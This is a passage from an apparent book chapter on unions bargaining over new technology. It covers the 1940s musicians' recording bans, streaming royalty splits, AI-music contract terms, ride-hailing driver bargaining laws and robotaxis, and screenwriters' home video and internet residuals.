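James Petrillo, a former trumpeter who became the AFM's president in 1940, led the union's members to stop making records for sale on August 1, 1942, a step Weber had not taken. The union was bargaining late, because radio stations and jukeboxes already relied on records, though nobody had measured how much of the country's music came from them. It could stop the companies from making new records with a band, but it could not stop anyone from playing old ones.

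The companies could hold out for a while. They stockpiled recordings in the weeks before the ban and searched their back catalogs for potential hits, according to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*. Singers did not count as musicians under the union's rules, so Frank Sinatra and others recorded with vocal groups behind them. The companies could not have sold many more records anyway, because of wartime limits on shellac, the material used to press discs. The Justice Department sued the union under antitrust law, but the courts dismissed the case because it grew out of a labor dispute.

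Decca broke with the other major record companies in September 1943 and signed a four-year agreement. It would pay between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record into a union fund, according to WorldHistory.us, and smaller companies accepted the same terms within months. RCA Victor and Columbia held out for another year. But their disagreement payoffs, in the bargaining model's terms, were falling as their stockpiles aged, their rivals recorded again and, from the summer of 1944, the government began to lift the limits on shellac. Both signed in November 1944, although Petrillo had by then refused President Roosevelt's request to end the ban. Motion Picture Herald (1944) quoted Petrillo as saying, "We had a grievance, and we won." Under the new contracts, another AFM strike would void the companies' agreements with their recording artists, so their stars could move to a rival.

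The fund used the royalties to pay union members to give free live performances, rather than paying the players on the records. The theory was that records had taken work from musicians everywhere, not just from those who recorded. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), a critical history from Local 802 AFM, argues that most of the recipients earned their living outside music, and adds that many members in the big cities suspected Petrillo of using the money to win re-election.

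Congress ended the arrangement with the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which barred employers from paying into a welfare fund that a union alone controlled. It also barred unions from making employers pay for work nobody did, a rule that Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* traces to Petrillo's strikes. Petrillo called a second ban on January 1, 1948, and settled it on December 14. Time's *Pass That Peace Pipe* reported that the two sides had been ready to agree all along if their lawyers could find a legal way to do so. Under the settlement, the companies would pay 1 percent of the retail price of records that sold for under a dollar, or three quarters of a cent on a 75-cent disc.

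An independent trustee solved the legal problem. The American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2020) still requires the record companies to choose the trustee, who must act in the public interest and not as the union's representative. The trustee spends the money on free concerts and pays the musicians the local union rate. Recording musicians had been on strike for about a third of the 1940s, mostly for the benefit of other people. Later contracts added a separate Special Payments Fund for those who play on recording sessions.

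The Music Performance Trust Fund still exists and receives streaming money. The American Federation of Musicians' *New Recording Agreement* (2017) announced that the major labels would, for the first time, pay part of their on-demand streaming revenue into both the trust fund and the union's pension fund. But smaller labels' streaming payments go to the pension fund, according to the union's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026). The trust fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that three companies supplied about 97 percent of its income from the industry. The fund gave out $4.6 million for 4,728 performances, a little under $1,000 each.

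The bans therefore won a payment that has lasted more than 80 years, although the union bargained long after records had spread. The union succeeded because the companies needed musicians for each new record, whereas theater owners with sound projectors did not need them. Sunk investment mattered little. But the payment was always small, and the settlements did not limit how often a radio station could use a record in place of a band.

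### Two ways to divide streaming money

The unions' first terms for streaming date from 1994, when hardly anyone could stream music. US copyright law then entitled songwriters, but not record labels or performers, to payment when a recording was broadcast. The labels wanted Congress to give labels and performers a right to payment for digital transmissions, and they wanted the unions' help in lobbying for it. The AFM and the singers' union, AFTRA, agreed to help on terms that the labels signed in advance.

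The proposed law would set the shares for digital radio, meaning services that do not let the listener pick the song. The owner of the recording, usually a label, would get 50 percent, the featured artist 45 percent, and session musicians and session singers the remaining 5 percent, half to each group. For services that let listeners choose their songs, the labels would negotiate their own prices, and they promised the session musicians and singers 1 percent of what they received. Congress passed the law in 1995.

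Suppose a digital radio service and an on-demand service each pay $1,000 to use a recording. The first column below follows the statute. The second follows the 1994 promise and assumes that the artist's label contract gives a 25 percent royalty.

| Who gets it | Digital radio | On-demand streaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | $500 | $740 |
| Featured artist | $450 | $250 |
| Session musicians | $25 | $5 |
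| Session singers | $25 | $5 |

The real gap is often wider. SoundExchange, the nonprofit that collects the digital radio money, pays performers directly, and its *Unaudited Annual Report for 2025* (2026) notes that recording artists hold half of its board seats. On-demand money passes through the label, which first recovers the advance it paid the artist. An artist who still owes $250 or more on an advance gets nothing from the second column. The $5 for session musicians does not reach those who played on the song either, because in 2012 the AFM redirected it to the pension fund without crediting any particular musician.

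Listeners pay more than the $1,000 in the example, because an on-demand service keeps roughly 30 percent of its revenue and songwriters and their publishers get about 15 percent. Of $1,000 in subscriptions, about $550 reaches the recording side, so the artist would get about $137 and the session musicians and singers $5.50 between them.

The same unions negotiated both shares at the same time, so timing cannot explain the difference. In 1994 the labels wanted the unions' support for a bill, and the unions got the better split written into it. The labels cannot change that split without going back to Congress. The 1 percent was a contract term that ran for ten years, and the unions have had to bargain over it since. Labels could also argue for treating on-demand services differently because a listener who can play any song at any time has little reason to buy it, so these services replace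 the sales that pay for recording.

The better split also applies to the smaller market. Media Confidential's *Streaming Boosts Music Revenues* (2026) reports trade body figures showing that streaming of all kinds brought in more than $22 billion of the industry's $31.7 billion worldwide in 2025, and that paid subscriptions alone made up 52 percent of the total. Even so, the fund that distributes the session performers' 5 percent paid out a record $91 million in 2023, according to Griffin's *AFM & SAG-AFTRA Fund Distributes Record $91 Million in Royalties* (2023). That money includes some foreign royalties, and non-union performers also receive it.

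An early contract formula for downloads had the same weakness. Under terms that took effect in 2004, months after Apple opened its online music store, the labels owed nothing on a song's first 10,000 downloads. From 2005 they owed 0.5 percent of the wholesale price on the rest. A song that sold 20,000 downloads in 2005 at 70 cents wholesale would have yielded $35 for all its session musicians to share.

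The unions have since improved the on-demand terms, but slowly. The 2017 agreement with the major labels came after streaming had passed half of US recorded-music revenue, so it was late by the dating used here. It still produced guaranteed annual payments to a pension fund that badly needed them. AFTRA is now part of SAG-AFTRA, formed when it merged with the actors' union. Under SAG-AFTRA's contract with the labels, the share of streaming revenue on which labels owe health and pension contributions rose from 50 percent to 75 percent in January 2025 and will rise to 100 percent on December 31, 2026 (SAG-AFTRA, 2024).

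### Why featured artists bargain alone

A session violinist is an employee for the length of the session and is covered by a union minimum rate, which is $488.29 for three hours in 2026. Featured artists negotiate their own royalty rates, though singers who sign with a major label also get some union terms, such as health coverage. An artist who releases music independently has no employer to bargain with and takes whatever rate the streaming service or distributor offers.

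Joint bargaining by independent artists would run into competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits independent businesses from agreeing on prices, though an exemption protects unions of employees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers in private practice who defended poor clients for a fee set by the city. They had all stopped taking new cases until the city paid more, and the Court held that this was illegal price-fixing, although the lawyers were poorly paid and many people sympathized with them. A thousand independent artists who pulled their songs from Spotify until it raised its rates would risk the same result. By contrast, Universal, Sony and Warner each negotiate with Spotify and may lawfully set terms for their whole catalogs.

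The line between employees and businesses is not perfectly clear. In a 1968 case about the AFM, the Court let the union set minimum prices for bandleaders who worked as contractors, because a leader who undercut those prices would put pressure on the wages of the band's musicians. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys could strike over pay even if they were contractors, because they were selling only their labor. The European Commission said the same year that it would not use competition law against collective agreements by self-employed people who work much like employees. American musicians could try to rely on the jockeys' case, but most recording artists also own or license recordings, which makes the argument harder. Some places have passed laws that let ride-hailing drivers bargain, but musicians have no equivalent.

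### What streaming pays

The fullest official evidence on earnings comes from the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority, which finished a study of music streaming in November 2022, calculated that an artist with 12 million UK streams in a year could expect to earn about £12,000 from them, or a tenth of a penny a stream. Over 60 percent of streams went to the top 0.4 percent of artists. An earlier study for the UK's Intellectual Property Office surveyed music creators and found that most had earned less than £20,000 from music in 2019.

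The labels reply that streaming rescued an industry that piracy had nearly ruined. Even in 2019, US spending on recorded music was only half its 1999 peak after inflation. Labels also point out that they pay for recording and marketing and lose money on most new artists. The UK study partly supported them. It found that the average royalty rate in the major labels' deals rose from 19.7 percent in 2012 to 23.3 percent in 2021. It found no sign of large and lasting excess profits at the labels or the streaming services, and concluded that more competition would not free up much money for artists. The services add that they already pass on about 70 percent of their revenue.

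These answers address the size of the total better than how it is divided. The regulator asked whether competition was working, but a market can be competitive even if its workers get a small share. The digital radio split shows that a different division can work, although a label that had to hand over 45 percent on every service would probably pay smaller advances.

Remedies have been late and modest. In July 2025, after pressure from the government, the UK's major labels agreed to voluntary principles. They promised daily expenses for songwriters at writing sessions, higher fees for session musicians, and help for artists on old contracts, including writing off some unrecovered advances. Groups representing artists and songwriters said this fell well short. They had wanted a legal right to a share of streaming income. A 2021 bill in Parliament would have created that right, but it did not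 pass.

In the United States, the oldest proposal concerns ordinary radio, which still pays performers nothing. The American Music Fairness Act of 2025 would extend the digital radio license to broadcast stations, with caps for small ones, while a rival resolution backed by broadcasters opposes any such royalty (Hickey 2025). Other bills would let independent musicians bargain jointly with streaming services and AI developers, or add a fee to subscriptions that would go directly to artists. None of these had become law by the end of 2025.

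### AI-generated music

Services such as Suno and Udio turn a written request into a finished song, often with vocals. Nobody publishes a full count of their output, but the French streaming service Deezer classified about a tenth of its daily uploads as AI-generated in January 2025 and 44 percent in April 2026. Apple Music put the share of fully AI-made uploads at more than a third, according to ArtistDirect's *RIAA and IFPI Launch Voluntary AI-Labeling System for Music Tracks* (2026). Upload figures overstate how far AI music has spread, because people listen to few of these songs.

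The singers settled early, in 2024, when SAG-AFTRA's members approved a contract with the major labels with 97.69 percent in favor. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved*, a label needs a singer's written consent before it releases a recording made with a digital copy of his or her voice. The consent must be separate from the artist's main contract and describe the intended use. In the contract, the words "artist" and "singer" cover only humans.

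SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* (2025) lists what happens if a label does use the technology:

- A session singer whose voice it copies gets at least the fee for three songs on each project. Featured artists get whatever their royalty contract provides.
- The singer gets 48 hours' notice of any session to create the copy, and the session counts as paid work.
- If there is a dispute over consent, the label must take the song down or owe damages.
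- If a label releases a song with a wholly synthetic voice, it pays streaming royalties into a fund for singers.

These terms cover consent and payment but do not limit how much synthetic singing a label can release. The contract also does not bind Suno or anyone who uploads a song made with it.

The instrumentalists had less to rely on. The AFM's contract with the labels dates from March 2023, when AI music was a novelty. But its definition of a musician includes anyone who causes a computer "to play or produce music or sound", which might cover a person at a label who prompts a music generator. A general rule also requires a label to pay the players again if it licenses a recording for a purpose outside the agreement.

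The labels sued Suno and Udio for copyright infringement in 2024, then began to settle by licensing their catalogs to the two services. In June 2026 the AFM sued Universal and Warner companies in New York for licensing recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit over AI deal* reports that Warner has asked the judge to dismiss the case. When Warner announced its agreement with Suno, it said artists would choose whether to let the service use their voices and likenesses. That choice does little for most AFM members, such as session drummers, who have no recognizable voice to withhold.

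The AFM is also bargaining over AI directly. Its contract expired in January 2026, the parties extended it to July 31, and talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's label were due to resume on November 3. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), on an artists' rights blog, lists the union's three demands: consent before anyone trains AI on a performance, credit, and a share of the license fees. Judging by uploads, AI music is still spreading while the AFM bargains, two years behind the singers. One advantage of the delay is that the labels are now signing licenses, so there is money to claim. But the bans of the 1940s succeeded because the companies ran short of new recordings, and a generator already trained on a catalog would keep working through a strike.

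Featured artists have sued on their own. The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery brought a class action against Suno, claiming that it used artists' voices and likenesses without permission. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026 and that The Chicks and 15 other acts joined it. A class action lets independent artists act together without agreeing on prices, which avoids the competition-law problem. It can win damages for past use, but any license fee for future use would have to come from a settlement or each artist's own negotiations.

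## Taxi and ride-hailing drivers: late for the app, earlier for the driverless car

Competition law kept Uber and Lyft drivers from bargaining as a group, as it still does independent musicians, until Massachusetts, California and Illinois allowed it between 2024 and 2026. By then the apps had long overtaken traditional taxis in cities such as New York. Driverless taxis may replace these drivers, but they still carry few of the country's passengers, so the drivers could bargain over the new technology before it becomes widespread.

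### Licenses protected the owners

Most large American cities limited the number of taxis. New York had done so since 1937, and when Uber arrived it had about 13,000 permits, called medallions. The limit kept cabs full, but it mainly benefited medallion holders, and many drivers had no medallion.

New York's taxi fleet drivers unionized in the mid-1960s and won contracts that paid them a percentage of the fares. In 1979 the city let fleets lease cabs by the shift. Drivers who leased paid a fixed sum for twelve hours, kept the fares and counted as independent contractors, whom the National Labor Relations Act does not cover. The union shrank, and leasing became the norm in most US cities, though many Las Vegas drivers remained employees with union contracts. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, founded in 1998, could call strikes and lobby the city, but no fleet had to bargain with it.

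Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 and reached New York in 2011. Its cars took only prearranged rides, which did not require a medallion, and its drivers were contractors too. By 2017 the apps provided more trips in New York than yellow cabs. Neither group of drivers had a recognized union by then.

Because drivers paid a fixed lease, losing fares to the apps cut their income by a larger percentage than it cut their fares. Suppose a driver takes in $260 on a shift, pays $120 for the cab and $40 for fuel, and keeps $100. If the apps take a tenth of the fares, the driver keeps $74, a 26 percent loss of income, unless the fleet cuts the lease.

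Drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion did worse. Medallion prices fell from over $1 million in 2014 to less than $200,000 by 2018. Uber caused only part of the fall, because, as *The New York Times* reported in 2019, lenders and brokers had inflated the price with loans that many immigrant owner-drivers could never have repaid. In November 2021, after weeks of protest outside City Hall and a hunger strike, the city, the Alliance and the largest lender agreed to cut each eligible loan to $200,000, less than half of what many owners had owed. The city paid $30,000 of that and guaranteed the rest.

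App drivers also got their first pay floor from the city. New York capped the number of app cars in 2018, and from February 2019 it required the large apps to pay at least

$$\frac{0.631 \times \text{miles} + 0.287 \times \text{minutes}}{0.58}$$

dollars for each trip. The 0.58 was the share of their working time that drivers spent with a passenger, so dividing by it paid them for the time between fares. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes had to pay $23. The aim was $17.22 an hour after expenses, and the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich, whom the city had hired to design the floor, estimated that 85 percent of drivers were earning less. The formula also rewarded apps for keeping drivers busy, and in 2024 Uber and Lyft began shutting drivers out of the app at slow times. A union contract might have dealt with that directly, but there was none.

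### What Uber did to taxi drivers' earnings

The best-known US estimate of Uber's effect on taxi drivers' earnings comes from Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey (2018). *Drivers of Disruption?* uses the fact that Uber entered metropolitan areas in different years to compare earnings before and after each entry with earnings in areas it had not yet reached. Taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to those elsewhere, but the number of people driving conventional taxis did not fall. An earlier version of the paper found that the number of self-employed drivers, a category that includes Uber's, rose by about half.

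Uber tended to start in large cities where demand was growing, which could hide some of the damage. The census survey used in the study also cannot show what happened to drivers who had bought medallions. But a similar comparison in Taiwan gave a consistent result. Hung-Hao Chang (2017) found that taxi drivers' revenue fell by about 12 percent in Uber's first year and 18 percent by its third.

Peter Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, estimated that Uber riders in four cities got $2.9 billion of value in 2015 beyond what they paid, or about $1.60 for every dollar spent. Uber rounds its surge prices, so riders in almost identical conditions see different fares, and the estimate is based on how many turned down the higher fare. Uber supplied the data, and one of its economists was a co-author.

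The new drivers gained something as well. Joshua Angrist, Sydnee Caldwell and Jonathan Hall (2021), in *Uber versus Taxi*, offered random groups of Boston Uber drivers a kind of virtual taxi lease, in which they paid a fixed fee up front and kept the money Uber would have taken from each fare. Many drivers who would have come out ahead refused it. Angrist and colleagues concluded that drivers benefit considerably from being able to work without a lease, which is a point against the old taxi system that its defenders seldom answer. (Hall also worked for Uber.)

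Lawrence Mishel (2018) of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor, estimated that ride-hailing drivers earned the equivalent of a $9.21 hourly wage after accounting for expenses and missing benefits. One Los Angeles driver told Buhl (2026), in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*, that she netted between $6 and $10 an hour, down from $30 eight years earlier. Her account is only one case, but it fits the incentives, since an app that pays by the trip loses little by signing up more drivers than it needs.

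### From employee status to bargaining laws

Drivers' advocates first tried to get app drivers classified as employees, and they came closest in California. A 2018 ruling by the state supreme court and a 2019 statute made it hard for companies to treat such workers as contractors. Uber, Lyft and other apps responded by spending over $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020. It kept drivers as contractors and gave them a minimum rate for time spent on trips and a health subsidy. Courts later struck down a few provisions, including one that hindered driver bargaining, and left the rest in force.

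That opening made possible a compromise, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025), which lets drivers bargain while leaving Proposition 22 in place. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored the bill, and Uber and Lyft accepted it as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they had to carry. Drivers United, a rival drivers' group, objected in *AB 1340 Giveaway!* that the companies would save millions while drivers were promised no money.

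The Massachusetts attorney general had already sued over whether drivers were employees, and in June 2024 the companies settled by agreeing to pay at least $32.50 for each hour a driver spends on trips. That November voters passed Question 3, a bargaining law backed by SEIU and the Machinists union. Illinois followed with a similar law in August 2026, and Minnesota legislators have introduced a bill.

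Unlike ordinary American labor law, the laws require the state to approve any agreement. Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union* calls the negotiated terms "recommendations", which are not binding until the state's labor secretary approves them. This requirement is partly meant to protect the bargaining from competition law. Seattle passed its own driver-bargaining ordinance in 2015, but a federal appeals court held in 2018 that the city lacked that protection because the state had not clearly authorized or supervised the arrangement. Massachusetts therefore wrote both into its statute. Mondaq's *Massachusetts rideshare drivers sign up for unionization* still expects a court challenge on competition, constitutional and federal labor law grounds.

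### How a drivers' union wins certification

Massachusetts counts drivers as active if they completed more rides in the past six months than the median among drivers with at least five. A union that signs up 5 percent of active drivers gets everyone's contact details, and the companies must notify drivers that it is organizing. At 25 percent, the state certifies the union without an election as the representative of all drivers in the industry, unless a rival union or a group of opponents also shows 25 percent within seven days.

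If 80,000 people drove at least five times, about 40,000 would count as active, and 10,000 signatures would be enough to bring in a union. LRI Online, a consultancy that advises employers, objects in *Sectoral Bargaining Strikes Again* that about one driver in eight can impose a union on the rest. The objection has force, since a union needs a majority of the votes cast to win a federal election. But half the drivers barely work, and those who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter can vote on any agreement.

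| | Massachusetts | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Ballot measure, November 2024 | Statute, October 2025 |
| Active driver | Above the median number of rides, among those with at least 5 | At or above the median, among those with at least 20 |
| Union | App Drivers Union | California Gig Workers Union |
| Certified | May 22, 2026 | September 9, 2026 |
| Drivers it claims to represent | 70,000 to 100,000 | About 800,000 |

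The App Drivers Union is a joint project of the Machinists and 32BJ SEIU, a union of building service workers. The California union had signatures from more than 30 percent of active drivers, according to *California Rideshare Union Recognized* (Song, 2026). Its base is three SEIU locals.

Bargaining covers the whole industry at once. In Massachusetts, if the companies do not form an association to negotiate, a deal needs approval from at least two companies that together have 80 percent of the market, which in practice gives Uber a veto. The law also provides a way around a veto. If the two sides have no agreement 180 days after certification, either can ask for a mediator, and 30 days later for arbitration. The arbitrator must consider the cost of living and what the companies can afford, and the result again goes to the labor secretary.

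Arbitration changes what each side can expect if they fail to agree. Under federal law, a union that cannot get a contract has to strike or go without. Here the alternative to a deal is whatever an arbitrator would probably award, so a company gains less by stalling. But before arbitration can start, the regular drivers vote on whether to go ahead or drop the union. A company that believed the drivers were losing patience might want to get to that vote.

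Talks in Massachusetts began in August 2026. *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026) reports that by mid-November the parties had tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration, disagreed over deactivation (the apps' term for cutting off a driver's account), and had not yet turned to pay. The union described drivers locked out because they shared a name with someone else, or because facial recognition failed after they shaved. Lyft answered that drivers should have meaningful recourse but that it must be able to act quickly on safety. The 180 days ran out on November 18, so either side can now ask for the mediator. In California, negotiations had not begun when the union won certification.

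### Should drivers have held out for employee status?

People who want drivers to have unions disagree about these laws. In *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, Fong (2026) asks whether unions are legitimizing Uber and Lyft's business model by bargaining inside it. As contractors, drivers have no federal minimum wage, no overtime and no federal safety protection. Fong cites median gross earnings of $21.92 per hour of driving, from an earnings-tracking app, and a California drivers' group's estimate that drivers take home about $6.20 an hour after accounting for waiting time and expenses. The group campaigns for employee status and Fong doesn't test its estimate, but drivers do take home less than their gross pay.

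Fong's preferred example is British Columbia, which reclassified platform workers as employees in 2023. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionized, and in April 2026 they won a contract, the first of its kind in North America. Fong also points to California, where SEIU pursued industry-wide bargaining for fast-food workers. The workers got a $20 minimum wage and a council of employers and workers, but the governor has not appointed a chair and the council has not met for over a year.

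The case for the new laws is that the alternative works badly in the United States. OnLabor's *Massachusetts creates new state model for rideshare collective bargaining* argues that even if federal law covered drivers, they would struggle to reach one another, while the companies can message all of them at any time. If drivers still won a vote, federal law would not force the companies to agree to a contract. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes a similar argument for industry-wide bargaining where workers never share a workplace. Victoria has only 1,000 drivers, compared with 70,000 or more in Massachusetts, and they bargain under Canadian law.

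So far the record favors Victoria, where drivers have a contract, but the comparison will be fairer once Massachusetts has been through arbitration. The two routes are also less compatible than their supporters tend to admit, because both state laws exclude anyone who is an employee under federal labor law. If Massachusetts drivers won employee status, they would lose the industry-wide unit and the arbitrator.

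### Where driverless taxis run

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. It began in Phoenix and spread to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and in early 2026 it planned to expand across 20 cities, including Dallas, Orlando and London. It aimed for a million paid US rides a week by the end of that year, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. Passengers book through Waymo's own app in most places, but through Uber in Austin and Atlanta.

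*Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure that robotaxis made up less than 0.5 percent of Uber's trips in 2026. A clause signed now would therefore be early by the dating used here, at least for Uber's business, and especially early in Boston, where Waymo is still testing. In San Francisco, however, the data firm YipitData estimated in 2025 that Waymo already carried more rides than Lyft within Waymo's service area, so a California clause would come during the spread in that city.

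Both unions want such a clause. Forry (2026) reported in *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract* that the Massachusetts union's demands include limits on driverless taxis. The California union counts job losses to Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, among its priorities.

### Can drivers bargain over them at all?

The Massachusetts law does not mention driverless cars. It requires companies to bargain over "wages, benefits, and terms and conditions of work", including but not limited to the rules for deactivation. The union can argue that this open-ended wording covers driverless cars, and can cite an instruction that courts read the law liberally. One factor for the arbitrator is whether drivers have "a reasonable expectation of uninterrupted work", though the phrase comes from a passage on settling disputes over dismissal. The companies can answer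 that the choice of cars is a business decision, as Justice Stewart argued about machinery in 1964. No court has ruled on the question under the new law.

Even if the union cannot bargain over the decision to use robotaxis, it can probably bargain over the effects on pay. It could ask for a fee on every robotaxi trip an app dispatches, paid into a fund for drivers, much as East Coast dockworkers collected a royalty on containers. Or it could ask for a guaranteed minimum of trips or earnings. Either demand would look more like a wage demand than a veto, so it should be easier to defend before an arbitrator.

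The harder problem is that an agreement would not bind every company running robotaxis. The Massachusetts law applies to companies that connect passengers with drivers, and the state currently lists Uber, Lyft and three smaller firms. California's law covers only people who use a personal vehicle. A company that owns its cars, has no drivers and takes bookings through its own app falls outside both laws. Contract limits on Uber's robotaxis would not restrict Waymo's, and might send Waymo more customers. This fits fairly well with the model of competing firms in which bargaining with one employer barely slows automation, except that here even an agreement covering the entire industry, as the law defines it, would miss the company doing most of the automating.

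Strikes have the same weakness. Dockworkers could stop a port because nobody else could run the cranes. If Waymo operated in Boston and the city's drivers logged off, its cars would keep running and pick up some of their passengers. Drivers have never had leverage over Waymo, and they lose leverage over the ride-hailing companies with each robotaxi that arrives, which is an argument for settling with those companies soon.

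### Keeping the cars out by law

Drivers have had more success with politicians. In spring 2026 Eric Paley, the economic development secretary of Massachusetts, raised a plan to let companies like Waymo operate there without drivers. *The Boston Globe* reported on November 30 that the administration had dropped it after labor leaders objected. According to Bennett's summary of the episode, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (2026), the labor leaders had met Paley in April and May and warned that driverless cars would cost union jobs and spread to trucking and public transit. The economic development bill that followed contained no language allowing driverless cars, and neither chamber of the legislature added any.

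Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits the new drivers' union. The union took part, but the state did not certify it until May 22, so most or all of those meetings took place before it had the right to bargain. Opposition also began earlier and extended beyond the drivers' union. The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025) describes unions rallying against driverless-car bills at the State House in June 2025. The Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, were prominent among them.

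Union certification was not necessary to stop a robotaxi plan in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed pilot robotaxi services outside New York City in January 2026 and withdrew the plan in February after resistance from legislators and unions. By May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026), bills favorable to the industry had stalled in at least eight states, including Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. None of these four states had a certified union of app drivers, but the opponents included the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation, which have members and money in every state capital.

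They also had help from Uber, which has been lobbying for rules that would make any robotaxi operator run a mixed fleet. In New Jersey, Sellers reports, it proposed that human drivers handle at least 85 percent of rides during a three-year pilot. Such a rule would keep Waymo from building a fully driverless rival that needs no Uber app. Waymo argues that it already coexists with human drivers in several cities without such a rule. The president of 32BJ SEIU acknowledged that Uber and labor had sometimes been on the same side, and that this had helped delay the cars, but does not count on it lasting. One former Uber executive said that for driverless cars to scale, "drivers have to lose," and the company has put more than $10 billion into vehicle purchases and stakes in driverless-car companies.

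Opponents of these campaigns argue that they lead to avoidable deaths, as in Reason's *The people fighting technology that could save thousands of lives* (2026). Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. If that holds as the fleet grows, a ban would mean more injuries to riders and pedestrians, who have no seat in the talks between unions and governors. Unions dispute the safety record, and Boston officials have also worried about congestion. Governments could allow the cars and compensate the drivers, but none of the blocked bills seems to have gotten as far as such an offer.

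A political veto has kept Waymo off the market in Boston, which no contract with Uber could do, but it pays drivers nothing and lasts only until a legislature changes its mind. New York's medallion owners had also depended on a legal limit on their competitors. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reported that the Massachusetts unions were back before the legislature's Transportation Committee in October 2026. The governor could revive the plan in a later bill. While the cars are still shut out, the unions can offer their consent to a law that lets them in, in return for a payment to drivers on each trip.

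## Screenwriters and actors: home video, the internet and AI

Ride-hailing drivers won the right to bargain only after the app had changed their trade, but Hollywood's screenwriters signed their first contract with the studios in 1941, before home video, the internet, subscription streaming or generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) reached them. The West and East branches of their union, the Writers Guild of America, jointly negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, the networks and the main streaming services. The Guild signed an early clause on each of the four technologies, with very different results.

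Much of this bargaining has been over residuals, the payments a credited writer receives when a film or show is reused. Much like the musicians' record royalty, they began as compensation for displaced work. According to Writers Guild of America West (2022), the Guild sought the first television residuals in 1953 because it believed that each rerun replaced a new program somebody would have been hired to write.

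### Home video and the missing 80 percent

The Guild won its first home video clause after a four-month strike in 1973, according to Writers Guild of America East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains*, though the West branch's guide dates the clause to 1971. Hardly any household had a video player in either year. The clause entitled writers to 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross receipts from cassettes.

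When cassettes became a big business, the studios paid the percentage on a much smaller sum, the "producer's gross". Because cassettes, unlike television licenses, had to be manufactured, packaged and shipped, the studios counted about a fifth of the money as the film's earnings and the rest as the video business's. If a studio's video arm takes in $10 for a cassette, a writer paid 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross gets 12 cents. Under the studios' 1980s offer of 1.5 percent of the producer's gross, which would be $2, the writer gets 3 cents.

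The Directors Guild accepted that offer in July 1984, with the rate rising to 1.8 percent after the first $1 million. In March 1985 nearly 72 percent of the writers who voted rejected it along with the rest of the contract, the Los Angeles Times' *Movie and TV Writers Vote Industry Strike* reported. Only 61 percent then voted to strike, and a group calling itself the Union Blues campaigned against a walkout. The strike collapsed after two weeks, and the Writers Guild accepted the directors' formula.

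The formula has lasted more than 40 years. Writers Guild of America West's *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025) still lists rates of 1.5 and 1.8 percent for DVDs, and the 2026 contract did not change them. Americans spent $16.5 billion on DVDs in 2006, when the market was at its peak. Assuming that half of this reached the studios, HuffPost's *Reflections on Residuals* estimates that writers received $25 million to $30 million. The original rate of 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross would have brought them $99 million.

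The Guild had anticipated home video and had a decent rate on paper, so the bad formula did not come from misjudging the technology. The Guild lost because the studios could dispute the base to which the rate applied, and because a sister union had already settled on the smaller base. Lock-in explains why the formula survived.

### The internet and the strike of 2007–08

The Guild won its first residual for internet use in 2001, six years before Netflix began streaming. Studios agreed to pay 1.2 percent of the license fee when a film or television show was rented online, including by subscription. By 2007 the larger issue was whether the Guild's contract would apply to programs made for the internet.

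The writers struck on November 5, 2007, and stayed out for about 100 days. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Contract Bulletins*, a narrower version of the terms would have covered an internet drama only if it derived from a show already under the contract, and would have left out original programs, comedy-variety and serials. The final terms covered nearly everything. Next TV's *Tentative WGA Pact Sets New-Media Residuals* lists three ways for a program to qualify: a professional writer wrote it, it derived from a covered show, or its budget exceeded $15,000 a minute, $300,000 a program or $500,000 a series order. A writer with one television credit counted as a professional. A company could keep a $400,000 web series outside the contract if beginners wrote it, but not if an established writer did.

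The strike deserves only part of the credit. In January 2008, while the writers were still on strike, the Directors Guild of America announced an agreement that gave its members jurisdiction over internet programs with the same budget thresholds. The strike presumably helped the directors too, since it gave the studios a strong reason to show that they could settle with a guild.

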